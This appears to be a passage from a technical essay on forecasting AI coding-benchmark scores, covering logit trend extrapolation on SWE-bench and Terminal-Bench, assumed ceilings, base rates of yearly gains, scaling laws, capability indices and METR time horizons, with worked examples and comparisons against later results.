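GPT-4o's score probably wasn't the record at the time. On the full SWE-bench, GPT-4o scored 16% with its best harness, while the leading agent scored 20%. With the same proportional lead on Verified, that agent would have scored about 41%. Starting from 41% lowers the forecast only to about 99%, so a better baseline wouldn't have made the forecast accurate.

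The remaining problems were also unusual. o3 scored 71.7%, leaving about 142 of the 500 problems unsolved. Only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour, so length can't explain most of the failures. OpenAI's later audit suggests that flawed tests explain many of them. Epoch AI doubted that flaws had kept the record at about 80%, since at least one model had solved 87% of the problems at some point. It thought the shortfall might be chance. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey, 88%, was also too high, though by much less.

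### The scores from 2023 to 2026

The longer history mixes two test sets, so logits from before and after the switch are not comparable. The table marks the switch.

| Date | Test set | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench (full) | 1.96% (Claude 2) | −3.91 |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench (full) | 20% (best agent) | −1.39 |
| August 2024 | Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | −0.70 |
| December 2024 | Verified | 71.7% (o3) | 0.93 |
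| August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% | 1.09 |
| End of 2025 | Verified | 80.9% | 1.44 |
| April 2026 | Verified | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 2.73 |
| July 2026 | Verified | 96.0% (Claude Opus 5) | 3.18 |

GPT-4o scores 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified, a difference of 0.96 logits. A forecaster who drew a single line from Claude 2 to o3 would count this difference between test sets as progress, and it would make up about a fifth of the total gain.

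In February 2026, OpenAI pointed out that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Extending the 2025 gain of 0.51 logits for another year would have given a forecast of 87.6% for the end of 2026. But in April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected users. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave an average of 96.0% over five trials. The 2026 forecast would have been too low because it extended a period of slow progress, whereas the 2025 forecast had extended a period of fast progress and was too high.

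A longer window would have given a better forecast. From August 2024 to the end of 2025, the record gained 2.14 logits in about sixteen and a half months. At that pace it would reach about 95% at the end of 2026, though it had in fact passed 95% by July. This is a single case, worked out with hindsight. Still, forecasters are less likely to mistake a burst or a lull for the normal pace if their window includes both.

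Scores jumped in April on other versions of SWE-bench as well as Verified. Hugo Bowne-Anderson's web page *SWE-bench* summarises Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on four versions. From the first model to the second, Verified rose by 1.30 logits, Pro by 1.12 (from 53.4% to 77.8%), the version with several programming languages by 0.67, and the version whose problem descriptions include images by 1.35. A fault peculiar to Verified can't account for all four gains, but memorised solutions might account for part of them, since all four versions use public code. *How good is Mythos?* warns about memorisation and puts the model roughly three months ahead of the trend on Pro, where it did best, but only a month or two ahead on many other high-quality benchmarks.

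#### SWE-bench Pro

The record on SWE-bench Pro rose much faster. OpenAI reports an increase from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 2.60 logits. Twelve more months at the same rate in logits would bring it to 99.5%.

SWE-bench Pro scores show signs of a plateau, though. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% in April 2026, and Anthropic's July figures were 80% for Claude Fable 5 and 79.2% for Opus 5. The audit in the discussion of *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* implies a ceiling between 76% and 85%, and all three scores fall in that range. But Verified scores seemed equally stuck at about 81% in February, two months before a model scored 93.9%. Anthropic also says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, so there was little reason to expect it to set a new record in July.

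#### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can finish tasks by typing commands into a terminal, is the hardest of these series to extrapolate because its scores come from several versions and harnesses. In April 2026, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported Anthropic's results for version 2.0, which were 82% for Mythos Preview and 75.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In June, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, which lists models run in the Terminus 2 harness, had the newer GPT-5.5 in first place with 73.2%. Combining those figures into one series would make GPT-5.5 look worse than GPT-5.4.

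Comparing scores from different sources can just as easily overstate progress. R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% on version 2.1, using OpenAI's Codex harness. That is 0.61 logits above Vals AI's figure for the same model, a larger difference than Verified's record gained in all of 2025. On Vals AI's list, which leaves out Mythos Preview, the best model from February or earlier is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 67.4%, so the record rose by less than 6 points in about four months.

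The series ended when the team behind Terminal-Bench followed version 2.1 with FrontierBench, a set of 74 harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 82.7% on version 2.1 but scored 21.1% on FrontierBench. Opus 5 reached 43.3%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a score of 43.5% for Opus 5 on "Terminal-Bench 3.0", which may be the same test under another name.

Even with the same model and harness, a FrontierBench score depends on the settings. Anthropic's runs of Opus 5 ranged from 25% at low reasoning effort to 44.4% at the second-highest setting. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, but in 26% of its trials a safety filter passed work to the weaker Opus 4.8. The next Fable model could therefore score higher just because Anthropic adjusts the filter.

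By November 2026, developers had again switched to newer benchmark versions when reporting scores for their own new models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists 69.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierSWE v2. IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型* gives the same model 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, against 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5 had scored 53.5% on FrontierCode 1.1 in July. Because the benchmark version changed, the lower November score doesn't show whether the models got worse.

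### Ceilings

If some problems are impossible, the S-curve should level off below 100%. For a ceiling $L$, the transformation becomes $\ln\big(p/(L-p)\big)$, and the forecaster multiplies the S-curve by $L$ when converting back.

With a ceiling of 90%, the trend from GPT-4o to o3 gives a forecast of 89.9% for the end of 2025 instead of 99.7%, which halves the error. But the trend is so steep that the forecast ends up near whatever ceiling the forecaster chooses, so the improvement comes from the choice of ceiling rather than from the trend.

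A year later, the same caution would have made the forecast worse. These are the predictions for the end of 2026 from the long window, August 2024 to the end of 2025:

| Assumed ceiling | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 95% | 92% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 87% | 86% |

There was reasonable evidence for each of the lower ceilings. Epoch AI's estimate of the error rate implied a ceiling of 90–95%, and 87% was the share of problems that at least one model had solved in its runs. Opus 5 had exceeded all of these ceilings by July. A participant in the discussion of *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had held back an analysis of Verified scores because it seemed clear to him that the benchmark would level off well below 100%. He wasn't sure that a score of 93.9% was possible.

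OpenAI's audit shows why scores could exceed these ceilings. Opus 5 failed 20 of the 500 problems on average, so it must have passed at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. As on SWE-bench Pro, models can pass faulty problems by luck or memory. An audit therefore gives the score at which progress should get harder for a system that doesn't rely on either, but other systems can exceed that score. Spreading the forecast over several ceilings, including 100%, is safer than picking one.

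The ceiling also can't be determined from the scores before the record starts to flatten. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits three shapes to record scores on several benchmarks: a straight line, a logistic curve, which is the symmetrical S that the logit assumes, and a Gompertz curve, which rises faster early on and then levels off more gradually. It compares them using AIC, a statistic that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the logistic curve fit best, with a ceiling of 94%, but its AIC was only 0.2 points better than the Gompertz curve's, too little to tell them apart. For HumanEval, the short Python problems on which OpenAI tested Codex, the best fit had an impossible ceiling of 104%.

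METR faced the same difficulty with its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) fits an exponential to 12 record-holding models. According to its appendix, the early part of an S-curve looks almost identical to an exponential, so it is "essentially impossible" to predict a plateau without signs of levelling off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* gets a closer fit with an S-curve, but the paper notes that the comparison with METR's curve isn't rigorous because the S-curve model has more parameters. A closer fit to past scores is also weak evidence about next year's scores.

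### Base rates of yearly gains

A forecaster can look at how much other benchmarks gained in the year after reaching a similar score, instead of extending one benchmark's trend. This protects the forecast against a few unusual months in any one series. Epoch AI's review of AI Digest's survey includes two more cases, Cybench and OSWorld, though neither is strictly a programming benchmark. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.

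| Benchmark and period | Start | End | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (full), October 2023 to August 2024 | 1.96% | 20% | 18 | 2.53 |
| SWE-bench Pro, eight months to mid-2026 | 23.3% | 80.3% | 57 | 2.60 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 72.6% | 48 | 2.10 |
| Verified, August 2024 to August 2025 | 33.2% | 74.9% | 42 | 1.79 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 82% | 47 | 2.14 |
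| Verified, December 2024 to December 2025 | 71.7% | 80.9% | 9 | 0.51 |
| Verified, August 2025 to July 2026 | 74.9% | 96.0% | 21 | 2.08 |

The four benchmarks that started between 23% and 35% all reached between 72% and 82% a year later. Only two cases started above 70%. They cover overlapping periods on the same benchmark, and one gain is four times the other in logits.

A forecaster can apply the median gain of 2.10 logits to FrontierBench. Opus 5 scored 43.3% in July 2026, which is −0.27 in logits. Adding 2.10 gives a median forecast of 86% for July 2027. The smallest gain in the table would give 56% and the largest 91%.

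That range is still too narrow. Without the row for Verified in 2025, the gains in the table run from 1.79 to 2.60 logits. Gains of that size would have raised Verified's score from 71.7% to between 94% and 97%, but it reached only 80.9%. A forecaster in December 2024 would have had even less data, because most of the other gains hadn't happened yet. The only complete case in the table at the time was the full SWE-bench, and its gain would have led to a forecast of 97%.

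The sample is also biased because people keep reporting scores on benchmarks where models are improving, so a benchmark that stalled is less likely to end up in such a table. Two of the rows cover well under a year, so the largest yearly gains are probably higher than shown. For FrontierBench, a range of 0.3 to 3.5 logits would be more sensible. These endpoints are a matter of judgement. They give success rates of 51% to 96%, a range that extends much further below the median than above it because the S-curve compresses the top end when the forecaster converts logits back to percentages.

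Even the recorded outcomes can change. Epoch AI first reported OSWorld's 2025 result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which adds 0.30 logits to the year's gain.

### Scales without a maximum

Contest ratings have no upper limit, so a forecaster can extend them in a straight line without a logit. Magnus Vinding did this for Codeforces in early 2025 in *Naive projection about o4 and beyond*. Codeforces uses Elo-style ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 of beating the other contestant. Vinding noted that OpenAI's o3-mini rated about 400 points above o1-mini at the same computing cost, and that people at OpenAI estimated that a training run took around three months. He therefore added 400 points every three months, which gave 2,400 for a model called o4 in March 2025, 3,600 for o7 in December and 4,400 for o9 in June 2026, though only two people had ever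 reached 4,000.

He called the projection naive and meant it as a baseline for judging whether progress was slowing down or speeding up. It is a better baseline than most trends in record scores because it keeps the cost constant, so a developer can't match it just by spending more on each problem.

Little evidence supports the pace itself. Vinding also cited jumps of about 400 points from GPT-4o to o1-preview and from o1-preview to o1-mini, but OpenAI released those two o1 models on the same day, so the second jump gives no information about speed. Only the interval from o1-mini to o3-mini supports the rate at constant cost. His precedents show that ratings can rise in a straight line, but not that they rise this fast. Ratings on a leaderboard for language models had been rising by about 20 points a month, or 60 every three months.

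The projected release schedule soon proved wrong. OpenAI never released an o5, o6 or o7, and by December 2025 its newest models were in the GPT-5 series. A question based on the projection should therefore ask for the best rating achieved by a certain date at o1-mini's cost, whatever the model is called.

Ratings don't entirely avoid the ceiling either. Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants, and a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem that matches their own rating. If a benchmark's problems are spread evenly between 800 and 3,500, a system in the middle of that range that gains 400 points will solve roughly another 15% of them. At Vinding's pace, a system that started at o3-mini's level of about 2,050 would be rated above the hardest problems within a year, and after that its success rate could hardly rise however much its rating did. The rating would also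 become hard to measure. At 4,400, no human would be within 400 points of the system, so the estimate would depend on the handful of contests it lost.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of capability. Extrapolating the trend in this measure to October 2028 gives a gain over the best existing model of three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper converts that gain into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a wide 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The method doesn't model what drives the trend, so it can't predict a slowdown or an acceleration.

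A general scale can also rank models in the wrong order for programming. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on its overall index, 166 to 164, but behind it on its software engineering index, 164 to 167. The software index is the better starting point for forecasting results on a programming benchmark.

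## Forecasting the success rate from scaling laws

A two-step forecast uses much more data than extrapolating a benchmark's own record scores, of which there are sometimes only a handful. The forecaster first predicts how capable next year's models will be in general, from their training compute or release date, and then estimates the success rate such models would achieve on the benchmark. Many of these forecasts use a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to compute, data or model size. The approach can even work for a benchmark too new to have a trend, as long as scores are available for a dozen or so existing models.

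### OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4

OpenAI made an early forecast of this kind while it was still training GPT-4. It wanted to know how the model would do on HumanEval, its set of short Python problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained smaller models in a similar way, none with more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured how often they solved each problem. It then fitted a power law:

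$$-\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ln(\text{pass rate}(C))\big] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $P$ is a set of problems, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants fitted to the small models' results. The left side is the negative of the average logarithm of the pass rates. It equals 0 for a model that always succeeds and grows as the model fails more often. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by the same factor. As an invented example, suppose a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.7, from 2.0 to 1.4. Another thousandfold increase would multiply it by 0.7 three more times, to 0.48, and the corresponding pass rate would rise from 25% to 62%.

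The 62% is a geometric mean, because it comes from averaging logarithms, and hard problems pull it down sharply. It is therefore lower than the success rate a company would announce. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its success rate is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. To convert between the two, a forecaster also has to know how widely the pass rates vary between problems.

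A second difficulty is that zero has no logarithm, and a small model's pass rate is zero on any problem it never solves. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems, which are worth up to 9 points of the score, and sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult the smaller models found them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

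*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) examines a similar formula on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but adds a constant for errors that extra compute doesn't remove:

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = E_0(k) + C_0(k)\, C^{-\alpha(k)}$$

The constant $E_0$ shrinks as the number of attempts $k$ grows and is practically zero at about 100 attempts. With a single attempt, however, an $E_0$ of 0.1 would keep the pass rate below about 90% however much compute the developer used. OpenAI's formula has no such constant. That might be why it overestimated the pass rate on the easiest problems, where most of the remaining failures come from a few errors that persist as compute grows, but OpenAI gave no explanation.

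OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, so it couldn't have adjusted the curve to fit the result. But only OpenAI could have made this forecast, because outsiders didn't have the small models and OpenAI kept the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 secret. The forecast also took the size of the training run as given. Someone predicting next year's best score also has to predict how large the runs will be and how much training methods will improve.

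### A common capability factor

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used existing public models instead of training small ones for the purpose. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including HumanEval. Each family is a set of models that a developer trained at different sizes.

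They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture how the models differ. One combination, PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. It is roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, so it works as a measure of general capability. Two more combinations, which emphasise reasoning and programming, bring the total to about 97%.

Within a family, these measures rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The lines differ between families because some developers get more capability out of the same compute. For a model in family $f$ with capabilities $S$, the two steps are

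$$S = \theta_f \ln C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{success rate} = \sigma(w \cdot S + a),$$

where $\sigma$ converts a logit back into a success rate. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ belong to the family, while $w$ and $a$ belong to the benchmark and are the same for every developer's models. This is the main advantage of the method. A traditional scaling law has to rely on the three to five models in one family, but here models from all 21 families help to fit the curve from capability to success rate.

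Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicting the scores of 30 larger ones. They included tasks on which other researchers had seen sudden jumps in ability, such as unscrambling words. With this many models, the jumps were steep but smooth curves, and the capability measures predicted them much better than training compute did. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 models released between then and September. The predictions were again accurate.

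Their most relevant test for programming agents used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that take many steps. They fitted the curve only to models that scored over 10 points below the top models, then accurately predicted the top models' scores. But there were only three scores to predict, two for GPT-4 and one for Claude 2. HumanEval had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks.

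All these tests also start from a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks. Nobody has next year's scores yet, so a forecaster needs a way to predict capability.

### Six routes from a date or a compute budget to a score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Govind Pimpale and three colleagues, February 2025) compares six ways to forecast a benchmark score from either training compute or release date. Two fit an S-curve directly to the score. The other four first fit a straight line to a measure of capability, then an S-curve from that measure to the score. The measure is either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two models' answers.

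They tested the six routes on 38 models and six benchmarks, which covered areas such as maths, science and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and fitted each route to the oldest group to predict the second, then to the two oldest to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points for the record-holding models.

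| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Via Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Via PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The route from release date through PC-1 did best, probably because each half uses the better predictor. Release date reflects better training methods, which a compute figure misses, as well as growing compute. It works well for record-holders, though it is a poor guide to models in general. PC-1 was the best guide to a model's score on a benchmark left out of its calculation, with an error of 6.8 points, compared with 8.0 for Elo ratings and 14.6 for release date alone. This route can also use every model to fit the S-curve from capability to score, while a direct fit has only the few record-holders.

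These differences are small for such a noisy test. Each group contained few record-holders, and some test periods lasted only two months. None of the six benchmarks tested programming, so 8.2 points is not a reliable estimate of the error in forecasting a programming benchmark a year ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues based their actual forecasts on release date and Elo, the second-best route, because developers rarely disclose training compute and many frontier models lacked the scores needed for PC-1. They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. The first was for models in a simple harness, in which they ran 17 models themselves. It had a command line, Python and a file editor, with limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The second forecast added the best scores from public leaderboards, where developers had put far more work into prompts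 and retries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted success rates for January 2026 of 54% with the simple harness and 87% with the best harnesses. These figures appear in the paper's abstract and results, but its list of contributions gives 55% and 85%. The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the 87% forecast was about 6 points, or 0.46 logits, too high. The straight line through GPT-4o and o3 had been 19 points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecast would be too low, because their method made no allowance for reasoning models.

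They also estimated that the best score would reach 90% in March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, so their central estimate was about a month early. The record had stalled below their curve before it jumped.

The 54% forecast is harder to check, because someone would have to run the best models of January 2026 in the same simple harness with the same limits.

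The same method did worse on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks. It predicted 66% for the best harnesses in January 2026, but the best score at the end of 2025 was already 82%, so the forecast was at least 16 points too low, or 0.85 logits. The root-mean-square error of the two forecasts is about 12 points, somewhat more than the 9.5 points in the backtest. Two outcomes are too few to measure the method's accuracy, but they suggest that the 6-point error was lucky.

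### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Calculating PC-1 requires nearly every model to have taken the same tests. This becomes impractical over several years, as old benchmarks become too easy and developers drop them. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem. Anson Ho and colleagues describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

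$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means the benchmark's problems are similar in difficulty, so scores rise quickly once models can solve some of them. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The other scores can be missing because two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with them.

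On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The record has risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Multiplying this gain by a benchmark's slope gives the expected yearly rise in the logit of its score. If the best model scores 35% on a benchmark with a slope of 3, the logit rises by 1.65, from −0.62 to 1.03, which gives a forecast of 74% for the following year. The interval for yearly progress gives a range of 68% to 80%. This range leaves out error in the slope and in the fit to this benchmark, so the real uncertainty is larger.

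When nearly all models score close to zero on a new benchmark, the data come from the flat bottom of the S-curve. Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty, which would make a forecast based on it too low. Starting from the best model's actual score, as in the example, avoids some of the error, but a slope estimated from near-zero scores is also unreliable.

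Another weakness is that the index measures ability as a single number, while developers specialise. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. If Anthropic is likely to hold the record next year, a forecaster should raise the prediction by roughly as much as Claude models have been scoring above the curve.

### Converting a time horizon into a success rate

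METR's time horizon can also serve as the measure of capability. METR assumes that a model's logit falls by the same amount each time the task becomes twice as long. If the model has a 50% time horizon of $h$, its success rate on tasks that take a skilled human a time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(s \log_2(h/t)\big),$$

where $s$ is the number of logits per doubling. Any two horizons for the same model are enough to work out $s$. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original results for that model, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A forecast for 8-hour tasks then takes four steps:

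1. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings. Over that distance the logit falls from 1.39 (80%) to 0 (50%), so $s$ is about 0.41.
2. Eight hours is 480 minutes, or 0.73 doublings more than 289. The logit is −0.30, which means a success rate of about 43%.
3. If the horizon doubles three times in the next year, the logit rises by 1.22 to 0.92.
4. That gives a success rate of about 71%.

The forecast depends on assumptions that a forecaster can vary one at a time:

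| Assumption | Success on 8-hour tasks | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 logits per doubling, horizon doubles every 4 months | 43% | 71% |
| Horizon doubles every 7 months | 43% | 60% |
| 80% horizon stays at 27 minutes | 43% | 62% |
| 0.70 logits per doubling | 37% | 83% |
| Constant chance of failure per minute | 32% | 87% |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. The third row covers the possibility that models get better at long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones. For example, Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

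The figure of 0.70 comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The last row applies that paper's half-life idea to Opus 4.5. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its success rate halves at a fixed interval, which is 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon. This gives 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the actual 15, but 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, compared with an actual 27. The half-life therefore describes the newer model poorly.

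#### From task lengths to a benchmark score

A benchmark contains tasks of many lengths, so the forecaster calculates a success rate for each length and averages them. In SWE-bench Verified, developers estimated that 196 problems would take under 15 minutes, 259 between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 over an hour. Suppose that the typical lengths in these groups are 8, 30 and 120 minutes. Opus 4.5's curve then gives success rates of 89%, 79% and 63%, and the average across all 500 problems is 81%, compared with the actual record of 80.9% at the time.

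With three more doublings, the forecast for late 2026 is 93%. The record reached 93.9% in April and 96.0% in July. The method is too rough to expect such close agreement. The typical lengths are guesses made with hindsight, and doubling all of them would lower the first figure to 75%. METR's tasks also differ from bug fixes in old Python projects, and the calculation ignores faulty tests, which lower the score, and memorised solutions, which raise it.

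#### What METR warned about in 2026

METR revised its horizon estimates twice in early 2026. In January, METR (2026) released an updated set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new horizons lay within the old confidence intervals, but a forecaster still shouldn't combine a 50% horizon from one set of tasks with an 80% horizon from the other. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which had penalised steep curves and made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake had generally made 80% horizons too low. Opus 4.5's horizons of 289 and 27 minutes are from before the correction, so the slope of 0.41 logits per doubling is probably somewhat too low.

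The larger problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR has about 230 tasks and none takes a human more than 30 hours, so the data barely constrain the long end of the curve for the best models. A different sample of tasks can change a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on all tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public ones. At 0.41 logits per doubling, that lowers the predicted success rate on 8-hour tasks from 56% to 48%. The horizon was longer on the full set because the model did very well on a few long public tasks, and METR found no sign that it had memorised the public ones.

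Failures on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Without the occasional failures on trivial tasks, the fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

Estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The estimates for the longest tasks are especially likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction for this would lower the 50% horizon of leading models by roughly 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

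#### Tests on tasks the curve hasn't seen

Two analyses in 2026 checked how well these curves predict results that weren't used to fit them. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it. Of the more than ten kinds of curve tested, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Much of the difference between models' slopes may therefore be noise, which is a good reason not to take 0.41 from Opus 4.5 alone.

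Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tried to improve on that shared-slope curve by allowing the relationship between human time and difficulty to bend. They used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Both of their versions scored better than the plain curve on all 12 measures, again on task families left out of the fit, though much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

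The bend suggests that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are about equally hard for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who works with tasks longer than half an hour can still use a constant number of logits per doubling, but should estimate it from tasks in that range. A single line fitted to all the tasks is probably too shallow outside the flat part, because it is fitted to the flat part too.

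Nguyen and Fithian also looked at repeated runs of the same system on the same task. The runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. A success rate of 43% on 8-hour tasks therefore means that the model can reliably do some of them and reliably fails others, rather than having a 43% chance on each. Extra attempts thus help less than the formula for independent tries suggests.

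Both tests hold out tasks but not AI systems, so they check whether a system's known capability predicts its success on new tasks. They can't show whether the horizon will keep doubling. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) sets up a test of whether the trend continues, by fitting it to models from before coding agents were widely used and comparing it with later models. It follows METR's rule for fitting trends and excludes models with horizons above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable measurements but also removes the models most likely to show that the old trend was too slow.

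#### If compute grows more slowly

The time horizon grew while companies were rapidly increasing their computing budgets. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a model in which computing power drives all progress, including the experiments that lead to better training methods. In this model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute growth halved, the time horizon would double one and a half times a year instead of three, and the forecast success rate on 8-hour tasks would fall from 71% to 58%.

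Evidence for the model comes partly from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the horizon rises roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. The model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute. For a forecast one year ahead, the choice made little difference when Whitfill and colleagues wrote, because OpenAI expected its compute to keep growing at about the old rate until 2028. It matters far more for later years. With OpenAI's projected budgets, a 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

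### Noise, new training methods and the best of many models

One objection to all these methods is that success on tasks is much less regular than loss, which scaling laws were made to predict. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, extrapolating ten times as far as it attempted for HumanEval. It also noted that a larger model sometimes does worse than a smaller one on a single problem. A slightly lower loss can fix the one line that made a program fail, or leave the program as broken as before.

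Averaging over hundreds of problems removes much of this noise, and capability measures based on actual test results avoid the step from loss to success. But some of the irregularity affects the whole benchmark and doesn't average out. Ho and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified scores predicted METR's time horizons less accurately than guessing the average horizon for every model. Both tests involve software, but developers have had strong reasons to optimise for SWE-bench Verified, which is more famous. The capability index predicted the horizons well, accounting for 85% of the variation in their logarithms ($R^2 = 0.85$).

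New training methods are a more serious problem. Ho and colleagues found that their method, applied in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. A separate analysis of the same index estimates that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. On a benchmark with a slope of 3 and a current best score of 35%, the slower pace would raise the best score to 61% after a year, and the faster pace would raise it to 81%.

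Extending a trend based on release dates assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving at about the usual rate, which is reasonable over five years but risky over one. Forecasters can assign some probability to both the slower and the faster pace, then update during the year. In simulations, the method of Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months if the data were only moderately noisy. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed, so one alarm isn't enough to justify abandoning the slower trend.

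The third difficulty is that the S-curve from capability to score describes a typical model, while most forecasting questions ask about the best one. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and their scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. On average, the best of the five will be 1.16 standard deviations, or 0.58 logits, above the curve. If the curve predicts 80%, the record will be around 88%. More companies, harnesses and repeated runs raise it further.

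The remedy is to add such a premium, but only if the data don't already include it. Pimpale and colleagues based their 87% forecast on leaderboard scores, which are already the best of many attempts, so adding a premium would have made that forecast worse. By contrast, the best model on a benchmark may have no time horizon, because METR may skip some releases or measure them late, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns. The forecast then starts from a weaker model and is likely to be too low.

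## Forecasting compute per solved problem

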